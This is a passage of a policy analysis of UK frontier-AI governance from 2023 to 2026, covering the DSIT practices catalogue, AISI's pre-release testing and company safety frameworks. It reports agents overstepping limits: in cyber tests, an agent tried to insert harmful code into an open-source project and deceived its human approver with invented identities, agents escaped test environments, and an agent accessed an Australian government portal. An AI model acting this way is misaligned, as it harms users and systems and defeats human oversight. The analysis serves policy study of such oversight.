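The UK government had not settled who should receive the companies' reports, and it admitted that this limited what they could share, even where sharing was desirable. In November 2023, a company whose model had just crossed a fraud threshold would probably have phoned someone it knew at the newly announced AISI. That would work well enough if the company was cooperative, but an uncooperative company could truthfully say that nobody had told it where to report.

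A company that ignored the catalogue risked only bad publicity, and only if outsiders noticed. In the earlier example of the careless company, nobody outside knew that the model had crossed the threshold, so journalists had nothing to report.

Existing law filled only a little of the gap. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government's reply to the consultation on its white paper, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical accountancy firm. The firm buys a recruitment tool that a British software company built on a foreign developer's model. The tool discriminates against a well-qualified applicant, who makes a legal claim. The accountancy firm would usually be liable under equality law, although it knows least about how the model works. The foreign developer, which trained the model on biased records, would probably escape liability.

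DSIT conceded that many UK regulators can struggle to enforce existing rules against developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. These models also have so many uses that they do not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit. The companies the catalogue addressed were therefore among those with the least clear legal responsibilities.

### The government's reasons for waiting

Ministers defended the voluntary approach mainly by arguing that the science was immature, that rules should be proportionate to risk, and that badly designed rules would hold back innovation. Sunak had promised in October 2023 not to "rush to regulate". In its reply to the consultation, DSIT added that binding measures introduced too soon could fail to address the risks. It saw the voluntary measures partly as a way to learn what worked before deciding what to require.

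Critics such as Stilgoe and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already argued against trusting companies to police themselves, and the government accepted much of this. DSIT wrote that commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and that intense competition to release more capable models made it important to watch whether companies complied. It expected voluntary governance to become much harder if more firms learned to build such models. It also thought that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, so ministers and their critics disagreed mainly about when to legislate.

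The value of waiting depends on what the government expected to learn. It could expect to learn a lot about risk thresholds, because nobody could say in 2023 which test score made a model too dangerous to release, and a number written into law might have looked wrong within a year. But the government did not need better testing to require a company to say who approves its releases. Britain had required something similar of banks since 2016.

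However, even a law about governance could have covered the wrong decisions. In 2023 most people were thinking about release. By 2026, AI agents had broken out of test environments and gained access to government systems before their developers had released them to anyone. A law about who approves a launch would have done little about that.

Proportionality was a weaker reason for delay, because DSIT proposed that any future rules should apply only to the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It suggested identifying them by the computing power used in training and by tests of dangerous capabilities. Such rules would not burden a small firm that makes recruitment software. A stronger argument for delay was that frontier developers, most of them American, might respond to British rules by launching products late in Britain or not at all.

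### Conditions for a law

In the same document, DSIT set out when it would consider legislating:

- Existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and the government had found a targeted way to reduce the risk.
- The government was not sufficiently confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
- Existing legal powers could not deal with the risk.
- A law would significantly reduce the risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

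To judge the second condition, whether companies were carrying out their promises effectively, ministers needed information from inside those companies that they had no right to. Their evidence would come largely from the companies' own reports and whatever access the companies chose to give AISI, so a company that hid its failures well would have made a law look less necessary.

DSIT listed accountability and corporate governance among the obligations that a law might contain, and asked whether developers of highly capable models should face specific corporate governance requirements. It also asked when it might be necessary to pause a model's development. Emerging Processes had left both corporate governance and pausing to the companies.

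### From Bletchley to the promised update

The government prepared Emerging Processes for the Bletchley Park summit, where 28 countries and the European Union accepted in a declaration that they shared responsibility for the risks of frontier AI. The companies set out their existing safety practices and agreed to let governments test their most powerful models. The agreement did not cover the companies' boards, committees or reporting lines.

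Three months later, in its reply to the consultation, DSIT called the catalogue "a useful starting point for future frameworks for action". It said it would encourage companies to develop their safety and scaling policies during 2024 and would update the catalogue by the end of the year.

No update seems to have appeared. In May 2026, more than 16 months after the deadline, the catalogue on the UK government's website still had its original date of 27 October 2023 and no sign of a revision. This may be partly because the Conservatives lost power in July 2024, and new ministers had no particular reason to keep Donelan's promise. But the need for revision remained. Officials had written in the catalogue that it would need regular updating because the technology was so new.

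By then the effort had moved to the companies' own documents. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed commitments to publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out their standing policies on severe risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group, all its members signed, and the commitments required signatories to publish before the Paris summit of February 2025. The commitments were also voluntary, but anyone could check whether a company had met the deadline.

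The nearest thing to a successor to the catalogue came from AISI. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, has a very similar title and summarised what companies, governments and researchers thought about writing a good framework. It made governance one of three main areas, alongside identifying risks and reducing them, whereas the catalogue had listed it as one of 42 practices. But the researchers tied the paper to the Seoul commitments, not to DSIT's promised update, and it covered frameworks for severe risks, while the catalogue also dealt with subjects such as labelling AI-generated images.

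The catalogue's omissions remained because there was no new edition. An update in late 2024 could have added a confidential channel for staff who think a model is unsafe and named AISI as the body companies should report incidents to, and neither change would have required an act of Parliament.

### AISI's access to models

The government put most of its work on external checks into AISI. By February 2024, leading companies had pledged to give the institute priority access to their models, and testing had begun. DSIT said that AISI was not a regulator. The institute would not certify any model as safe, because the available techniques could not support such a judgement. If it found a dangerous ability, it would talk to the developer about safeguards and work with the rest of government.

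This kind of access provides only part of the verification that DSIT had wanted. Like the outside testers of 2023, AISI can find out how a model behaves but doesn't automatically learn how the company acted on the results. In the fraud example, only the company could have postponed the launch, although AISI could have repeated the test.

The pledge was also vague about "priority access", which could mean several months with a version of the model without safeguards, or a few days with the finished product.

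At its best, the arrangement worked well. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) recounts Anthropic's September 2025 statement that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations not offered to the public, and internal security information. The researchers tried to get around early versions of its safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to what they found. This is the company's own account, but it describes closer access than a regulator with formal powers might have obtained, because engineers who want help tend to explain more than engineers under investigation.

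AISI also published results that were embarrassing for Anthropic. In cyber tests in 2026, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the 19 involved the model Claude Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and investigators found no real-world harm. As Ticong noted, AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and disabled Anthropic's cyber safeguards, so the tests did not show how the model behaves in ordinary commercial use.

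### The model that AISI did not receive

Anthropic launched the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to let AISI test it before release. This was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Similar organisations in the United States got access.

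The newspaper's sources were anonymous British officials. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language article that appears to follow the original report closely, quotes one as saying that national security officials feared the start of a trend in which AISI would stop receiving the most advanced models. Some officials suspected that the US administration had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but nobody had confirmed this.

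The British government was much calmer in public. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic, and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release the previous week. The statement did not dispute the report about Mythos 5.1. Minval Politika reported that Anthropic had declined to comment on the decision. Around the time of the launch, the company had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

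American pressure is a plausible explanation for Anthropic's refusal. In June 2026 the US government had temporarily banned foreigners from using Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5. But a general American ban on sharing new models with Britain would not fit the facts, because AISI had still been able to test Mythos 5, which Anthropic also restricted to selected American organisations, and OpenAI gave AISI access to Astra in the same month that Anthropic refused. Anthropic had also paused some outside cyber tests in August after problems with its own security controls, including the episode that AISI had reported. That might explain some caution, but it would not easily explain why American organisations could use the model and AISI could not.

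The timing of access matters because a developer can change a model's safeguards most easily before launch. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but cautioned that the test did not predict real-world behaviour. The improvement may well be real, and AISI was well placed to check it, having recently studied Mythos 5 in detail, but could not do so before the launch. The lack of a pre-launch check affected more people than the few who could use Mythos 5.1 because, as Ticong pointed out, the same underlying model powers Fable 5.1, which Anthropic made generally available with more restrictions.

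On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of advanced models, following work with leading developers and the US government. It did not name the models. Mythos 5.1 may have been among them, but it had already been in use for six weeks.

Companies had promised access, and AISI had no remedy when one of them withheld it. Complaining in public might have lost AISI access to the next model as well. Later that month Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. AISI depended on the goodwill of the companies it tested, so it had an obvious reason to be polite about them, although its report on Mythos 5 suggests it was still willing to publish bad news.

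### UK law in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, Britain still had no law designed for frontier AI safety. No statute required a developer to write a scaling policy, name an accountable executive or show a new model to AISI. Two parliamentary committees had called for change that autumn. The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an AI bill in September. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the country's safeguards. It praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagreed about safety.

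The MPs called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Several of their proposals would turn the catalogue's suggestions into duties.

| Subject | The catalogue, 2023 | The committee's proposal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
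| Acceptable risk | Companies set their own thresholds | Ministers decide which risks society should accept |
| Outside checks | Companies choose a way to let outsiders verify that they follow their policies | The regulator can require independent verification of safety claims |
| Pausing | Companies prepare to pause | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing, and delay or ban a release |
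| Incidents and near misses | Companies report them voluntarily | Companies must report them |
| Staff concerns | No protection for staff who report an unsafe model | Protected channels for whistleblowers |

The committee had heard evidence on the subjects DSIT left out of the catalogue. Former employees described commercial pressure, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can stop staff from raising concerns. Developers assured the MPs that they would not release an unsafe model. But Society for Computers & Law reported that the companies use different safety thresholds and that each judges whether its own models meet them.

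A British law would have limited reach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that companies based in the United States and China, outside UK jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could block the sale of an unsafe model in the UK, but would find it much harder to stop a training run in California. The MPs therefore also wanted ministers to seek international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, without delaying rules at home.

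The government was moving in the same direction, but more slowly. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. A few days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. The most concrete proposal in the Cabinet Office announcement was to consider how companies might report serious AI incidents and near misses, using the rules connected with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

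That bill was the closest Britain had to new law on the subject, and Parliament had not yet passed it. It would toughen cyber security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital, for example, would have to report a serious attack by an AI agent. The bill's main purpose was to protect such services, not to regulate how an AI company decides that a model is safe to release.

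On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough as AI became more capable, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how developers managed risks. AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

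In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI. The statement includes a promise to pass the cyber security bill but no plan for a bill on frontier AI.

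## How far companies adopted the governance practices, 2023 to 2026

By 2026, six of the seven companies that had responded to the UK government in October 2023 had a frontier safety framework. These frameworks cover governance more fully than the companies' earlier statements did. Companies made uneven progress on the practices DSIT had suggested, and moved furthest on one it had left out, giving staff a way to report concerns. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, which was the firmest promise of 2023.

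### From statements to frameworks

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, two months after telling the government it was still writing the policy. The first version committed the company to keep looking for new kinds of risk, because its existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found almost nothing like that commitment in any company's later policy, including OpenAI's.

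When Stelling and colleagues made their assessment, twelve companies had published the frameworks they had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and six had not.

Inflection was one of the six. In 2024 Microsoft hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and many of its staff, in a deal that *Meta Befriends Scale AI* likens to Amazon's with Adept AI and Google's with Character.AI. The voluntary policy that Inflection had set out in October 2023 did not bind them at Microsoft, and Microsoft had no obligation to adopt it.

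### Two sets of scores

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They assessed more than 100 pages of frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion and deducted marks for wording such as "may consider". One researcher gave the first scores for governance, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. The study covers only what companies promised in their frameworks, so a company with good governance that wrote little about it would score badly.

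The newest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, including answers to a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. The experts could weigh the evidence in each area as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. One of the six areas, "governance and accountability", has four indicators, one on the company's legal structure and three on whistleblowing, so a good grade there is weak evidence about the company's board. The index leaves out Amazon and Microsoft.

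| Company | Risk governance score, 2025 | Governance and accountability grade, 2026 | Whistleblowing policy score, 2026 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 35% | C | 5.4 |
| Microsoft | 25% | Not graded | Not scored |
| Amazon | 21% | Not graded | Not scored |
| Meta | 15% | D+ | 4.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C- | 5.6 |

Google DeepMind comes last in the first column but does fairly well in the others, mainly because the two groups looked at different evidence. Its framework contains very little about governance, but Google told the Future of Life Institute a lot about its whistleblowing rules in the questionnaire.

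Neither group was entirely detached. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance with 38%. The Future of Life Institute had helped DSIT with the catalogue, and on one indicator it gives companies credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion. It would score 75% on governance, compared with 20% for the median company, the widest gap in any of their four areas. They suggested that companies were failing to adopt existing methods, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. Methods for measuring AI risk, by contrast, may not exist yet. The UK government's main argument for waiting, that the science was immature,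 was therefore weakest for governance.

### Board approval

DSIT suggested that a company's board sign off its scaling policy, and Anthropic's board does so. Under the May 2025 version of the policy, which Stelling and colleagues scored, the directors also receive reports on what each model can do and how well its safeguards work. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board that Anthropic consults about policy changes, also receives these reports. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the right to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers.

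OpenAI gave its directors power over individual decisions, which DSIT had not suggested. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from executives and reverse their decisions. If OpenAI's managers had approved the fraud model in the earlier example, the committee could have stopped the launch, provided someone told it in time.

Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all scored 10% or less for oversight by a board-level risk committee. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute complained that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment. Google DeepMind's framework says only that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to it, a phrase that could mean the board or a committee several levels below it.

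Frontier AI is one of many businesses at these four companies, so their directors may have good reason to delegate it. But an outsider cannot tell from a phrase like Google DeepMind's whether the directors have delegated the subject or never discussed it.

### Named accountability

GovAI notes that Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its policy, which came out five weeks before the catalogue. The officer approves relevant decisions to train or deploy models and makes sure the company puts enough resources into carrying out the policy. The post still existed when the Future of Life Institute gathered its evidence in 2026.

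Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer makes decisions about risk or checks other people's decisions. An officer who has approved a release will find it hard to challenge that decision later, so a company that wants both jobs done needs two people.

Eight of the 12 companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. Microsoft has a Chief Responsible AI Officer but does not clearly define the job. It did better on a related criterion because its framework gives designated senior executives authority over risk. In 2023 it had named the two chairmen of a council but had not said who approved releases. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still advising Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer.

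DSIT had asked for named individuals, but most of these frameworks identify posts. This is sensible, because a name goes out of date as soon as the person resigns. It matters more that each post has one holder, who knows which decisions are theirs.

Companies made more progress in explaining when a model may go ahead, who decides and on what basis. Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each scored 75% for this, although Amazon and Meta had said very little about it in 2023. In April 2026, Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over a model. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous".

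### Separated roles

Companies have done less about separated roles, which DSIT had stressed most, than about almost anything else in the governance practice.

OpenAI has the strongest separate body, a Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence on each model and recommends what to do, and the company scored 90% for it. But OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group or decide without it, so it is much less useful against a determined chief executive than against a careless product team. The Future of Life Institute urged the company to remove the power to overrule.

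Amazon's reporting line can partly undo the separation between testers and developers. If a model exceeds one of Amazon's thresholds, the team that ran the test reports to the head of model development, the chief security officer and a senior lawyer. The head of model development runs the organisation that built the model, but the testers can also make their case to the other two. This is better than the single reporting line at the careless company in the fraud example.

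Google DeepMind said more about its checks in 2023 than it does in its framework. The council of senior leaders it described to the government may still review risky projects, but the framework gives the council no role in deciding what happens when a model reaches a threshold. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside the company could halt a deployment without executives' agreement.

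Internal audit, the third of the three lines that many banks use, is almost absent from these documents. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for it, including Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because it places its framework under the company's ordinary internal audit, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors examine the risks or only check that staff have followed the procedure.

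### Internal reporting of concerns

In October 2023, none of the seven companies mentioned a channel for employees to raise concerns, and DSIT had not suggested one. By May 2025 Anthropic had promised to let staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and to protect them from retaliation. Complaints about the officer would go to members of the board. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise an employer, in a way that would stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

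Microsoft's framework also offers anonymity and protection from retaliation through the company's existing channels. Most of the other companies scored 10% or less on this subject in 2025.

A year later, the Future of Life Institute scored whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, each out of 10. It drew most of the criteria from international standards and a European directive, and added some specific to AI. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full policy. Meta was still developing a procedure for reporting AI risks to its Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk.

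The four leading companies have similar totals, but their policies have different strengths. Anthropic alone received full marks for anonymous two-way communication, which lets an investigator ask further questions without learning who made the report. OpenAI received full marks for acknowledging a report within seven days and for telling the person within three months what had happened. Anthropic scored zero on both deadlines and on having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, where Google and OpenAI scored 10.

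At Anthropic, the tester in the fraud example could now report that the company was about to break its own policy. She could also report pressure to launch despite a worrying level of risk, even if nobody had broken a rule, but she might wait a long time for an answer to either report.

All nine companies scored zero on monitoring for retaliation after an investigation closes and on measuring whether their reporting system works. A company therefore cannot easily show that people use its channel or that their reports lead to any action.

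The reviewers also found companies whose conduct did not match their policies. Meta's score of 4.7 was reasonable by industry standards, but the company had actively enforced a non-disparagement agreement. The reviewers also pointed to complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. Employees deciding whether to speak up will probably pay more attention to how their company treated people who did so before than to the wording of its policy.

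### External verification

Among the companies that replied in 2023, Anthropic comes closest to the external compliance check that DSIT wanted. It commits to a third-party review about once a year, but limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that a report on a model's abilities reached the officer before launch, but would not assess whether the officer drew the right conclusion from it.

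G42 committed to annual external audits of its compliance. OpenAI requires outsiders to validate its security controls and stress-test its safeguards, but does not commit to auditing whether it follows its framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft each scored 10%. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, includes rules for choosing external reviewers of the company's risk reports and giving them access. The policy requires external review only in narrow circumstances, so the trust's new right to request a review could make such reviews more common.

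In the same month, the Future of Life Institute reported that almost no company had obtained an independent review of its safety tests. Some developers, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, paid their outside testers. Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they audit, but they work to established standards.

OpenAI also told the institute that outside testing finished only after many of the company's staff had started using the model. This weakness would be harmless for a chatbot that only gives advice, but an agent can act on computer systems as soon as the company switches it on.

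### Telling governments about incidents

DSIT had asked companies to report both incidents and near misses, but most of what their frameworks say about informing governments covers other matters. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protection than the company's second safety level. Google DeepMind "aims" to tell the authorities if a model reaches a critical threshold and poses a material risk to public safety. Amazon shares information about threats with government agencies. These commitments are useful, but they don't require the companies to report that something has already gone wrong.

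Promises of this kind can also weaken from one version of a framework to the next. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. By August its framework said it "may" do so. Stelling and colleagues found no published reason for the change.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) contains a fuller procedure. When staff learn of a possible incident, they assess its severity, investigate the cause and contain it. They then check whether any law requires a report. If none does, they consider whether some other contact with outsiders is "advisable", including under voluntary commitments.

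The procedure soon faced a real test when OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had gained access to an Australian government portal. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after it found out.

OpenAI needed some time to find out what the agent had done, and a hasty report might have been wrong. But a short warning on the first day, with details to follow, would have let the owner of the computer system start urgent work, such as closing the gap the agent came through and checking which records it opened.

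It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke the practice DSIT had suggested, because DSIT had neither defined the "substantial" harm that made an incident reportable nor set a deadline. OpenAI could argue that the access did no substantial harm, and that it reported the matter anyway. An Australian official could reply that a government, not the company, should judge how much harm an intruder in its own portal has done.

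The newer laws might not have helped much either. OpenAI wrote its framework for California and the European Union, and neither has an obvious interest in how quickly the Australian government hears about an intrusion. The framework also concentrates on severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. An agent that gets into a government website may do far less harm than that and still clearly show that the company's controls have failed. DSIT wanted companies to report near misses of this kind.

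### The withdrawn promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version and removed the promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. It now says it will consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described the policy as "the voluntary framework we use".

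*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, defends the change. According to the post, Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

A serious argument for the new position is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the less careful companies will have the most advanced models, and the pause may do little for public safety. It is also more honest for a company to make a conditional promise it means to keep than an absolute one it expects to break.

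Anthropic's original promise was valuable because it did not depend on what rivals did. It was already clear in 2023 that competition would create pressure to continue, and a commitment that lapses under competition offers no protection against that pressure. If every company will stop only when the others do, each can wait indefinitely. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

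The institute found that Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had also weakened or dropped their own pledges. Axios concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had created a lasting alternative.

Anthropic handled the withdrawal better than some other companies handled smaller changes, because it explained its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues contrasted this with other companies' unexplained revisions. METR had asked for this kind of openness in 2023.

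None of the practices in the catalogue would have prevented the change. Anthropic's board has authority over the policy, so the company could remove its most important commitment while following all its own rules, just as the directors in the fraud example could raise their own threshold. Board approval shows who is responsible for a policy, but it doesn't stop the board from later removing a commitment it approved.

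### Which practices became law

Legislators turned some of the companies' promises into legal duties while companies were loosening others. The main rules are California's SB 53, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The table shows the clearest examples of practices these rules cover.

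| Practice | Duty | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Large developers must publish one, and face fines of up to $1 million each time they break it | California |
| Accountability for risk | Companies that sign must allocate responsibility for managing severe risks | EU code |
| Internal reporting of concerns | Developers must provide an anonymous channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it | California and Illinois |
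| Protection of staff | Developers may not retaliate against covered employees who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law | California and Illinois |
| Safety culture | Companies that sign should promote a healthy attitude to risk, for example by reminding workers every year of the whistleblowing policy | EU code |
| Telling governments about incidents | Developers must report critical safety incidents by a deadline | California |

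The protection for staff who report a danger applies only if the danger is "specific and substantial" and comes from a catastrophic risk. A tester who reported that a model was good at defrauding bank customers would probably not qualify. She might have to rely on the other ground for protection, that her company had broken the law, for instance by ignoring a threshold in its own published framework.

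California's fines have a similar limit, because they depend on what a company has chosen to write in its framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as breaking a framework. A regulator can enforce "we will delay the release" much more easily than "we may consider a delay", so the fines could encourage lawyers to take firm promises out.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a good guide to what the law changed, because the company says that it wrote the document to meet such rules and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. Several provisions are firmer than anything in its 2023 statement:

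- The directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee severe risks for the purposes of EU rules.
- The company writes down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and what might make that judgement wrong.
- It reassesses the framework at least every 12 months.
- It publishes important changes, with the reasons for them, within 30 days.

The duty to explain changes fills a gap in the catalogue, which had no procedure for amending a policy. A company could still withdraw a promise, but it would have to do so openly and explain why.

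On other points the law seems to have changed little. The framework makes two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for compliance, but does not identify the executive who would answer for a bad decision. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for their views. Its legal department oversees updates to the framework, which suggests the company regards it largely as a compliance document. Anthropic also keeps two documents, a voluntary policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework published in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because they found it more comprehensive.

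### Whether the catalogue caused any of this

No company's framework seems to cite the UK government's catalogue of 42 practices. The omission is most telling in OpenAI's 2026 framework, which lists the influences on its approach but leaves out the catalogue. The list includes international and American standards for managing AI risk, the new laws, METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies and the practices of other companies.

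A company can follow advice without citing it, so the timing also helps show whether the catalogue had any influence. Anthropic published its policy, which included a Responsible Scaling Officer, before the catalogue came out. OpenAI was already writing its framework when it answered Donelan. Both companies would almost certainly have published something similar even if DSIT had published nothing.

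The promise made in Seoul explains why the companies that started later adopted these practices better than the catalogue does. Meta's first framework says in its opening lines that it is in line with the commitments the company signed in May 2024. Unlike the catalogue, the Seoul promise had a deadline and a list of signatories.

Much of what companies did next was a response to the law. According to the Future of Life Institute, five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. But GovAI also describes the companies' early frameworks as a foundation for those laws. California and the EU then required the whole industry to do some of what a few companies were already doing voluntarily.

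The six companies that answered the UK government in 2023 and later published frameworks averaged 26% for risk governance in the 2025 study. The six that had never received Donelan's letter averaged 19%. The difference comes entirely from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had begun their policies before the catalogue appeared. The other four companies that answered, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, averaged 18%. Twelve companies are too few to prove anything, and SaferAI's help may have raised G42's score, but the scores don't suggest that answering the government improved a company's governance.

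Companies began publishing policies on staff concerns, a topic DSIT had left out, but did little to separate roles, the practice it had called most important. This may be partly because a whistleblowing policy takes little effort to write, whereas an independent risk team can delay a valuable product.

Indirect influence is harder to rule out. The UK government presented scaling policies to every leading company in the autumn of 2023, and the Bletchley Park summit led to the Seoul summit. Officials who had worked on the catalogue may have carried its ideas into later negotiations. But METR and Anthropic had published the central idea in September 2023, so a phrase that appears in both the catalogue and a later framework could have come from METR or Anthropic.
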